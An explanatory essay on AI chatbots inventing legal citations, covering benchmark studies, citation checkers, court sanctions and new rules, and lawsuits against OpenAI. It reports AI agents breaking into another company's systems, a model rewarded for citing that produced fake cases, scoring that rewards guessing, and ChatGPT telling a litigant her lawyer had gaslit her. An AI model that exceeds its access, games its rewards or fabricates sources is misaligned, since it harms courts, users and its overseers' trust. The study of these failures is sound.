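When a mistake is predictable, anyone who could have designed the product to prevent it bears more responsibility, though the person who makes the mistake can still be at fault. OpenAI described overreliance in its GPT-4 system card. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* advises designers to use hedging language, but warns that this can backfire and needs testing with real users. Developers know that a product's wording affects how far people trust it, so they cannot treat that trust as entirely the user's doing.

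Blame for an invented citation depends on who filed it and what they knew. A self-represented person who believed a chatbot's fluent answer in early 2023 had little reason to suspect that it could invent a court case, and OpenAI's general warning did little to help. OpenAI should bear most of the responsibility for that mistake because it could easily have added a safeguard. A lawyer who made the same mistake deserves a substantial share of the blame, because lawyers have a duty to read the cases they cite, however those cases were found. Lawyers who signed an assistant's draft without reading it deserve at least as much blame, because their failure had little to do with how persuasive a chatbot is.

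Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, want courts to distinguish reckless misconduct from honest mistakes. A useful dividing line is when someone says that a particular citation is wrong. Trust in a chatbot may explain a filing made before then, but it explains very little afterwards. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one of his precedents was made up. He promised not to do it again, then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", Scientific American reports. When Rollo's opponents exposed his invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. According to Brinsa, a federal government lawyer told a court that his false quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake, and did not mention AI.

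The person who persists is almost entirely responsible for the harm from such conduct. This is true of much of what Judge Castel punished in *Mata*, but not of the hours Avianca's lawyers spent looking for seven cases before anyone had warned Schwartz.

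## Whether AI tools now invent fewer citations

On at least one test, the best models of late 2026 almost never invent citations. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, put questions based on real Thai court decisions to 33 models and looked up the sections of law that the models cited. Without a search tool, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections that the researchers could check, and all of them existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented 1 of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented 1 of 3,692.

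The test covered statutes (laws passed by a parliament), not court decisions. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of these models on American cases.

### What a near-perfect score on Thai statutes shows

Models can cite a real statute section more easily than a real case. A legal code numbers its sections in sequence, so if a model names a real code, almost any number in its range will match a real section. A case citation is right only if the name, volume and page all belong to the same case. The models' errors fit this explanation. Of the 19,815 citations invented by all 33 models, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and only 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

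A cited section can exist and still be the wrong one. When the commercial models could search Thai law, 36% to 61% of the sections they cited were ones the court had relied on. Many of the others were probably related provisions rather than mistakes, but checking only that a section exists doesn't show which were wrong. Finding no inventions in 6,157 citations also doesn't prove that the model never invents them, since the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,000.

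In November 2026, how often a chatbot invented law depended heavily on which model a person used. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections they cited from memory, while GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model that anyone can download, invented 53%. The best models can be expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $1.74 per question when it could search, and a company is unlikely to spend that much on every question from a free user.

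A search tool nearly eliminated invented sections for all 13 commercial models. Qwen3-8B had the same tool but never used it, and it invented 19.2% of its citations.

### Questions about federal cases, and tools sold to lawyers

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, was the first large study of how often general-purpose chatbots hallucinate about the law. Dahl's team asked the chatbots specific questions about randomly chosen American federal cases, such as what the court's main holding was. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Meta's Llama 2 on 88%.

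For questions about holdings, the researchers asked each one twice and counted a hallucination when the two answers conflicted. This method misses wrong answers that a model repeats. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these holdings by hand in Westlaw and found 258 wrong, while the original method had marked only 185 as hallucinated. The true rates for such questions were probably higher than the published ones. But the 58% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would have invented cases for Schwartz, because the researchers asked about real cases they supplied, whereas he asked ChatGPT to supply the cases.

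Legal publishers offered retrieval as the solution. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three products that use it, two from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis, and reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, so an answer could fail even if every case in it was real. Westlaw's AI tool had the highest rate and was accurate 42% of the time. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about half as often, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries, which may partly explain its lower rate.

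The products still made fewer errors than general models such as GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. But some companies had promised much more. Charlotin's history of the vendors' marketing, on the legal research site LLRX, reports that Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had said its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", then replaced "hallucination-free" with "trustworthy" in the title of the post that explained the claim. Harvey seems never to have made such a promise.

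LexisNexis promised less than it seemed to. A link to a real opinion proves that the opinion exists, but the sentence beside the link may still misdescribe it. The company's post said it was not promising perfection. At least one lawyer trusted the company more than that caveat warranted, quoted the assurance in court, and was fined $3,500.

Charlotin calls the Stanford study "old and outdated" and considers it foolish to use its figures against vendors in 2026. He is right that the figures describe products from 2024, and the Thai results make it easy to believe there have been large improvements since then. But his history compares advertisements, not error rates, so it can't show how accurate the legal products have become.

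### Eight versions of ChatGPT

The best evidence on fabricated citations in American legal drafts comes from Liu and colleagues at Princeton, who tested eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had once been the default for free users, which makes the sample especially relevant to people without lawyers.

The researchers collected real filings that contained AI hallucinations and wrote 92 prompts of the kind that might have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation not to waive a plaintiff's court fees, describes the plaintiff's finances in some detail, and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The eight models produced over 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in CourtListener and Westlaw.

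A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the case at the cited volume and page. One model, for example, cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but that page contains *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The definition leaves out real cases cited for propositions they do not support, so the rates understate total errors.

The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The share fell to 1.23% for the best versions of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise is too large to be plausibly due to chance (p = 0.001), but the comparison somewhat exaggerates it, because the baseline is the lowest rate in the series, and the lowest of several measurements is often low partly by luck. GPT-5.1's fabrication rate was still only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's.

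Case obscurity alone can't explain why the fabrication rate rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Newer models may cite more obscure cases, which are harder for a model to reproduce accurately. The median real case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. But GPT-4o still had the lowest fabrication rate.

In describing the experiment, Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web. If they could not, the rate for GPT-5.1 may be higher than the rate users of the ChatGPT website saw, since the website could search by then. The newest model in the experiment dates from November 2025, so the results do not cover the GPT-6 family, which OpenAI has since released. The paper's conclusion that these trends "will not self-correct as models improve" therefore goes further than the evidence from eight models, one of which had cut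 the rate twentyfold.

The published rates seem to show a steady improvement from 88% to almost zero, but they measure different things.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | A wrong or self-contradictory answer about a real case | Questions | 58% to 88% |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | A false statement, or a source that does not support the claim | Queries to legal products | 17% to 33% |
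| Liu and colleagues | No such case, or a name and reference that do not match | Citations in drafts | About 25%, then 1.23%, then 6.57% |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | No such section of Thai law | Citations from memory | 0% to 53% |

The fabrication rate can be several times higher when measured as the share of drafts containing a fake citation rather than the share of citations that are fake. The eight Princeton models wrote 92 drafts each, with an average of about 11 citations per draft. If every citation had a 6.57% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, about 53% of drafts would contain at least one fake. At the GPT-4o rate of 1.23%, about 13% of drafts would contain a fake, and at 25%, about 96% would. The real shares are probably lower, since fakes tend to cluster in the same drafts. The share of drafts matters more to a lawyer, because one invented case can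 lead to sanctions.

### Why models still guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, explains why a model often guesses when it lacks information about a case, though it could answer that it doesn't know. The paper, which is the research behind OpenAI's post of the same name, attributes the guessing to both what a model can learn and how developers grade it.

The first part concerns arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has finished its initial training and always answers should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share that never appear, because a slightly different collection of text would have swapped many of one kind for the other. The model can't work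 out the missing facts from patterns in the rest of the data.

Case law contains many such facts. A routine ruling on an airline's time limit may appear in only one or two documents, while *Brown v. Board of Education* and its page number appear in a great many. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks drawn from 1,000 American opinions, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 on retrieving the right citation from memory. Answering "I don't know" would presumably also score badly, so the score doesn't measure how often models invent citations.

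The second part of the explanation is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 5% sure of a citation therefore gains 0.05 points on average by guessing. Developers who train models to score well on such tests end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring. The test would state a confidence threshold, *t*, and ask the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

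*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.75.

| Chance of being right | Average score for guessing, usual test | Average score for guessing, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Guessing always improves a model's average score under the usual scoring, but with the penalty, a model that is 60% sure scores better by saying it is unsure. A lawyer would want a much higher threshold for case citations. At a threshold of *t* = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points.

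The remedy works only as far as a model can accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The designers of the most popular tests would also have to adopt it, because one strict test among dozens that reward guessing would change little.

Some models still guess when every holding they are offered is wrong. Demir gave ten models passages from American opinions with a cited case's holding removed, and several possible holdings to choose from. In 1,670 items he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. The six general language models wrongly picked a holding between 38% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini) of the time. These were small, cheap models, and Demir used a low reasoning setting for those that can reason step by step, so the strongest models might do better.

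The most cautious system in the same experiment was Jev, which is built to return a probability for each option instead of text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items with no right answer, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the items that had one, compared with less than 8% for the general models. Lawyers would usually prefer an unnecessary lookup to a false citation, but they may switch to a tool that guesses if theirs declines a quarter of the questions it could answer.

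Training can also encourage citation directly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), rewarding a legal model for producing citations raised the number of citation-like strings per answer from 0.056 to 0.609. The case names included *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles a real Supreme Court case, *Bowers v. Hardwick*. All 12 case names in one set of answers passed an automatic check of their form. According to the paper, only a database can show which of them are fake, which is the same problem Avianca's lawyers had with "Varghese".

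### Real cases used wrongly

A model with a search tool can take a case's name and number from a database, which removes most of the need to guess them. It still has to describe what the court decided, and it can get that wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 deliberately difficult conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. A factual claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support it. Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it. The remaining errors included many claims that cited real sources that did not support them.

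*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. It tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions written by practising American lawyers. The models could search the web and CourtListener. An answer passed only if it met every criterion the lawyers had set and all its sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, but on only 8.7% when it had to answer from memory in one attempt.

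Most of the failures were omissions, such as a missing statute or exception, so a 42.9% pass rate does not mean that 57.1% of the answers contained invented law. The source check is more relevant to invented citations. On average, about 27% of answers passed completely, and another 4.3% met every legal criterion but cited a web address that was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. So about one in seven answers that met every legal criterion had at least one bad source, though some of these were probably broken links to real cases.

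Errors of this kind can be hard to notice. In *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The chatbot could say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the appeal rules, a real rule that does set a 30-day deadline for appeals. But the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

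Checking citations can also miss errors caused by using the wrong version of a law. In one experiment, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the correct section of Thai law, but in its current wording instead of the wording in force when the court decided the case. Where the rule had changed, the quality of the answers fell by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The models still cited almost exactly the same sections, so a program that checked only the citations would have detected almost none of this decline.

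Above the Law describes a filing in which a lawyer named Guyer attributed the phrase "make a mockery of the law" to the Supreme Court's *Bostock* decision. The AI had taken the word "mockery" from other cases that *Bostock* cites. Those cases were real and helped his argument, but the quotation was false. The article suggests that such errors may be worse than invented cases, because everyone could overlook them and they could end up in a court's ruling.

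### Whether subtler errors are replacing invented cases

*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February 2026 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit said the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Demir found misrepresented authorities in about 42% of the matters in Charlotin's database.

This evidence shows that subtler errors are common, but not that they are becoming more common. In Ruohonen's analysis for Social Science Space, which ended in December 2025, fabricated citations were still the most frequent type of error. Misrepresentation is not new, since the invented "Varghese" opinion cited the real *In re Rimstat* for something that is not in that case.

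Subtler errors would also make up a growing share of bad citations if the only change were a decline in invented ones. Suppose that of 100 bad citations, 70 are invented and 30 misrepresent real cases. If better tools remove 90% of the invented ones, 7 remain alongside the same 30. Misrepresented cases then make up 81% of the errors instead of 30%, and a judge would reasonably feel that the problem had changed.

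Misrepresented cases would replace invented ones only if the same users kept filing unchecked drafts while their tools supplied real cases with false descriptions. That is quite likely, because search changes what the tool produces but not whether anyone reads it. Counting both types by filing date would show whether this is happening. Charlotin's database already distinguishes them, so much of the work is done.

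### Better tools and the decline in 2026

Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue", and he credits better models and tools for most of the fall in listed decisions during 2026. The Thai results support his view that the technology has improved, but they do not show that this caused the fall.

The first difficulty in testing Charlotin's explanation is that rulings lag behind filings. If the lag is usually about sixteen weeks, as in *Mata*, decisions from early 2026 concern drafts from autumn 2025, and decisions from summer 2026 concern drafts from that spring. A test would have to compare the chatbots people used in those two periods. The Princeton experiment stops at GPT-5.1, near the start of this span. *Legal Research Bench* covers models from the spring, but it measures complete answers and includes no earlier models for comparison.

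The history of ChatGPT is a second reason for doubt. Between GPT-3.5 and the best GPT-4o models, the share of fabricated citations fell from about 25% to 1.23%. Yet 2025 had far more listed decisions than the previous two years combined, presumably because growth in the number of people drafting with AI outweighed the improvement. Better tools could have reduced the count in 2026 only if they improved faster than use grew, or reached the careless users whom earlier improvements had missed. Search that runs automatically could have done that.

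Decisions added late to the list could also shrink the decline. In the spring of 2026, Scientific American quoted Charlotin describing a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but by November he had found more than 430 for each of the year's first two quarters.

A shift to subtler errors would reduce the count of court decisions even if people filed just as many bad citations. Suppose that courts notice half of all filings that cite an invented case but only a tenth of those that merely misrepresent real ones. If 1,000 filings misrepresented real cases instead of citing invented ones, the number of decisions would fall from 500 to 100. These shares are hypothetical, but misrepresentations are almost certainly harder to catch, because someone has to read the case to expose them.

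Better tools have probably reduced the number of invented cases in court papers, and this explanation fits the technical evidence better than any other single one. Nobody knows how much of the decline is due to better tools, or how much of it only reflects errors that nobody has spotted.

### AI as a citation checker

Software could also find other software's errors. Liu and colleagues built a test for this from real appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts, such as a wrong page number or a quotation with a word or two changed. They also added 300 AI-written summaries of holdings, most of them wrong. The checkers were agents that could search CourtListener and the web over many steps before deciding.

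Two measures describe how well a checker does. Recall is the share of the errors that it finds. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall and is useless, so researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
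|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

In a set of documents with 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would find about 84 of them and raise about 122 false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, would find about 63 and raise about 20 false alarms. Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but a lawyer might prefer GPT-5, because missing a fake citation can cost thousands of dollars, while checking a false alarm takes a few minutes. A court clerk with hundreds of briefs to screen would probably prefer Claude Code.

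Both tools would be less useful on ordinary briefs, which contain far fewer errors than the test did. If errors were a tenth as common and false alarms stayed the same, about 6% of the GPT-5 agent's warnings and 24% of Claude Code's would be correct. The person reading the warnings might soon stop taking them seriously.

The checkers did best on the kind of error that made *Mata* famous.

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
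|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page within the right case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case that does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The result in the first row is a little too favorable, because the researchers' non-existent citations used invented series of law reports, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", while ChatGPT's fakes in *Mata* named real series. But the citation for "Varghese" leads to a different case, like those in the second row, and GPT-5 caught all of those too. The trouble with page numbers is due more to limited access than to limited intelligence, since free databases often leave out the official page numbers that Westlaw and Lexis have.

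Even a simple check that a citation exists is only as reliable as the database it uses. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) examined checks against networks of citations taken from court decisions. It concluded that a failed lookup is good evidence of a fake once the network is dense enough, but that the share of failed lookups is not a hallucination rate.

Checking whether a case supports a claim is much easier once the checker has the right text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether each of 3,396 short claims was supported, contradicted or not addressed. The best model was 97% accurate. The models were worse at recognising when an opinion did not address a claim than when it contradicted one, and they did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the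 opinion did not cite.

An AI model wrote those claims, and real briefs may misuse cases in less obvious ways. Still, the result suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is obtaining the opinions, which a company with a complete database could solve. Someone who relies on Claude Code and free sources still has to read the cases it approves, because in the Princeton test it failed to catch about a third of the cases that did not support the claim.

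## What courts, regulators and AI companies did in response

Invented citations created pressure to act, as a defender of public release would expect, but mostly on the people who sign court papers. By late 2026 judges had fined lawyers, removed them from cases and reported them to their regulators. Florida had changed its court rules, and Texas was preparing to. No court appears to have ordered an AI developer to pay anyone for a fabricated citation.

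### Penalties after *Mata*

Judge Castel's $5,000 penalty looks small beside some that followed.

| Date | Court | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Federal court, New York (*Mata*) | One $5,000 penalty for two lawyers and their firm |
| January 2024 | Second Circuit (*Park*) | Referral to the court's disciplinary panel |
| December 2025 | Court in Chicago | $59,500 from a firm and one of its lawyers |
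| July 2026 | Federal bankruptcy court, Texas | $29,877 in legal fees and six hours of training |
| 2026 | Federal court, Mississippi | Removal of all four lawyers, on both sides |
| 2026 | Federal court, Massachusetts | Removal of a lawyer, and costs of up to $10,000 |
| 2026 | Florida appeals court | Fine and referral to the state bar |
| 2026 | Federal court, Delaware | $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers |
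| October 2026 | Federal court, New York | Nearly $39,000 in fees, after sanctions that had already ended the case |

A Florida court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In Texas, a bankruptcy judge took seven pages to list the errors in a lawyer's attempt to block requests for evidence. The lawyer said he had reused an old template without checking its citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the judge made him and his clients liable for 44.6 hours of the other side's work.

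In Delaware, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. LoDuca also signed a colleague's work in *Mata*, but he made things worse by lying to the court.

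Other judges were much more lenient. On 16 July 2026, two days after the Texas ruling, a federal judge in Michigan declined to punish government lawyers who had cited a nonexistent case, "Taylor v. Hott", in an immigration dispute. The judge had looked up the citation and found a case about commercial arbitration instead. On the same day, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, only told a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton, dissenting, found "an astonishing number" of wrong and even hallucinated citations in the lawyer's brief. He wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases, UIC Law Library reports.

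The largest penalties have clearly grown, but the typical one may not have. With more than 2,000 listed decisions, the harshest penalty would exceed Castel's even if judges had not changed their approach. Most of the large sums also reimburse opponents for their work. Avianca never requested reimbursement, so those sums are not comparable with Castel's penalty. The Delaware sanctions were smaller than his, and warnings were more common than fines in Ruohonen's analysis. Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison, which would track similar misconduct from year to year.

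### Rules on disclosing AI use and checking citations

Some judges wanted to know about AI use before anything went wrong. At the end of May 2023, while Schwartz was waiting for his hearing, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings, or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. That November the Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate for briefs. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

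A disclosure order works only if the lawyer who signs the statement knows how the draft was written. Several lawyers who apologised to courts said an assistant had used AI without telling them, so they could have signed a "no AI" certificate in good faith. Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI spreads. Westlaw and Lexis now include AI, so a judge may soon see the same statement on nearly every brief.

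Later rules mostly concern the citations themselves. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. A month later the Texas Supreme Court preliminarily approved changes to its rules for trials and appeals. Demir explains that under these changes, anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

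| Measure | What it demands | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr's order | A certificate that AI drafted nothing, or that a person checked what it drafted | Began in May 2023, for his own cases |
| Fifth Circuit proposal | A similar certificate for briefs | Dropped in June 2024 |
| Missouri federal court's notice | No generative AI in drafts by self-represented litigants | Already published by January 2024 |
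| California Rule 10.430 | Policies on courts' own use of AI, covering hallucinated output | In force since September 2025 |
| UK Upper Tribunal requirement | Confirmation that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point | Set out in a 2026 ruling |
| Florida rule | Verification that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Adopted in May 2026 |
| Texas proposal | A representation that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval in June 2026 |
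| State Bar of California proposal | Lawyers must verify that authorities exist and are accurate | Public comment closed in August 2026 |

The measures cover different errors. Florida's wording plainly covers fabricated citations, but it less clearly covers an accurate citation to a real case that does not hold what the lawyer claims. The Texas proposal mentions holdings, and the Upper Tribunal asks directly whether the authority supports the point. California's Rule 10.430 is unusual because it deals with errors that start inside a court, such as those an intern introduced into Judge Neals's order and a clerk into Judge Wingate's. However, both judges are federal, and the rule covers only state courts.

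Critics of new rules can fairly argue, as the Second Circuit did in *Park*, that lawyers already have these duties. A lawyer who ignores Rule 11's general promise may well ignore a more specific one.

A specific promise can still make misconduct easier to prove. In *Mata*, Castel had to find bad faith, which sloppy research alone would not have established. If Schwartz had declared in writing that he had looked up every case, the declaration would have been a lie. The wording matters because a lawyer who trusts a chatbot can sincerely declare a citation genuine when nobody has checked it, but would be lying if he declared it checked. Judge Starr's certificate covers the checking, whereas the Texas proposal, as Demir describes it, covers whether the citations are genuine.

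New rules may also be more useful to people without lawyers, who may never have heard of Rule 11. If a court form included an instruction to look up each case, they would see it just before filing.

### Whether penalties and publicity deterred anyone

When Willison wrote about *Mata* in May 2023, he suspected that the story would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later he quoted that prediction and called it naive. By then Charlotin's database listed 116 cases, 20 of them from May 2025.

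Publicity did not stop the problem, but it may have limited it. Far more lawyers were using AI in 2025 than in 2023, and the number of cases might have risen even more without the warnings.

If penalties deter people, the share of AI-assisted filings with a fake citation should fall soon after well-publicised rulings. The fall should be larger among lawyers than among self-represented people, who have no licence to lose. It should also be larger in strict courts than in lenient ones, and lawyers whom a court has punished should rarely reoffend. Researchers would have to sort the cases by filing date to check this.

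A rough comparison between lawyers and everyone else is now possible. Lawyers accounted for 42% of the American cases in October 2025 and about 40% in early June 2026, including about 39% of the 784 cases added in between. If publicity had halved the number of fakes from lawyers and left everyone else's unchanged, the lawyers' share would have dropped from 42% to about 27%.

This is evidence against a large deterrent effect on lawyers in that period, but it is not conclusive. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than self-represented people, which would hide some improvement in lawyers' behaviour. Some of the additional cases also date from before October 2025, and Charlotin found them late.

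In July UIC Law Library expected AI errors to increase before they decreased, and Charlotin's quarterly counts of decisions have fallen since then. The decline during 2026 is hard to attribute to *Mata*, because it began almost three years after that case and AI tools improved over the same period.

A little more encouragingly, only seven of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample were repeats by the same lawyer. Three of those came from one person within 30 days, probably too soon for a first penalty to have any effect. Other lawyers may have become more careful after a sanction, though some may just not have been caught again.

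Fines might deter so little partly because checking citations can cost a lawyer more than the expected penalty. At $300 an hour, the 100 minutes estimated earlier for checking 20 cases cost $500. If 1 unchecked brief in 10 contains a fake and someone exposes half of those, skipping the check leads to a penalty 5% of the time. A lawyer who thinks only about money would then save by skipping it unless the average penalty exceeds $10,000. If better tools reduced the share of briefs with a fake to 1 in 100, that threshold would rise to $100,000.

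These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may be worse than any fine. Referral to a regulator therefore probably deters lawyers more than a fine of a few thousand dollars. But no penalty can deter lawyers who do not know that chatbots invent cases, or that their assistant used one. Courts can address the first problem by publicising the risk and the second by insisting that lawyers check every draft they sign.

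Florida's new rule allows a better test, because researchers can compare the state with others that made no change. But a single state may have too few cases. If Florida's courts produced 20 listed decisions in the year before the rule and 10 in the year after, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the rule had no effect. A random audit of briefs would give a clearer answer.

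### The Georgia libel ruling

Lawsuits against the companies that design chatbots would put the pressure on them. In one decided case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, the chatbot had invented an accusation rather than a precedent.

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The ABA Journal reports that on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding neither negligence nor actual malice. In American libel law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is.

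The disclaimers were an important reason for the ruling, but not the only one. Judge Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the accusation, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes. The judge asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have concluded, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), and such a reader had good reasons for doubt.

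An AI company sued over invented precedents could not rely on the same combination of facts. Schwartz had seen no repeated warnings about "Varghese" and at first took it for a real case. Walters also sued over harm to his reputation, whereas Avianca lost time and money. The ruling came from a Georgia trial judge and does not bind courts elsewhere.

The law professor Eric Goldman considers Walters's case "bogus", but he sees some risk for developers in the judge's reasoning. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he welcomes her rejection of the idea that a developer is automatically liable for everything its model makes up. He also warns that judging a company by industry standards raises expensive questions, such as whether it should have adopted a newer safeguard that works better. If most chatbots looked up case citations before showing them, a company whose chatbot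 did not would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

An insurer, Nippon Life (2026), is suing OpenAI over the cost of answering court papers that a self-represented opponent wrote with ChatGPT. The lawsuit, which began on 4 March 2026, is the closest to Avianca's position.

The opponent, Graciela Dela Torre, had sued Nippon after it ended her disability benefits. She settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims and agreeing to a permanent dismissal. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he reminded her of what she had signed. Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that, according to Nippon, she then uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it replied that he had. Nippon alleges that she dismissed her lawyers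 and made more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, all written by ChatGPT, including one with a fabricated citation.

In its complaint, Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her to abuse the court process, and practising law in Illinois without a licence. It also cites *Mata* and *Park*, earlier rulings against lawyers, as proof that ChatGPT has a "documented history" of inventing citations.

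In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool, and that the quality of her arguments was a matter for her and the judge in her own cases. OpenAI also called the chatbot a research aid that "advances access to justice", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*.

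Kalish objects that OpenAI praises ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a program that only predicts words. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a legal handbook also helps people without knowing or intending anything, although a handbook does not read someone's letters and draft a motion in response. Kalish points out that an unlicensed friend who had done what ChatGPT allegedly did would clearly have broken the Illinois law, because its exemption covers only people who represent themselves.

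The other main dispute is over intent. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a maker is responsible for its tool. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It has pointed the judge to OpenAI's account of how its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In that account, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. On 9 October 2026 the case was still pending, and the request to dismiss it was in dispute.

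A victory for Nippon would do little to reduce hallucination. Practising law without a licence is illegal whether the advice is right or wrong, so the claim would apply equally to a chatbot that never invented a case. Most of Nippon's costs seem to come from the number of filings, and accurate citations would not have made those much cheaper to answer. A developer that lost on this ground would have more reason to stop giving legal help than to check its citations, and self-represented people would lose the useful help too.

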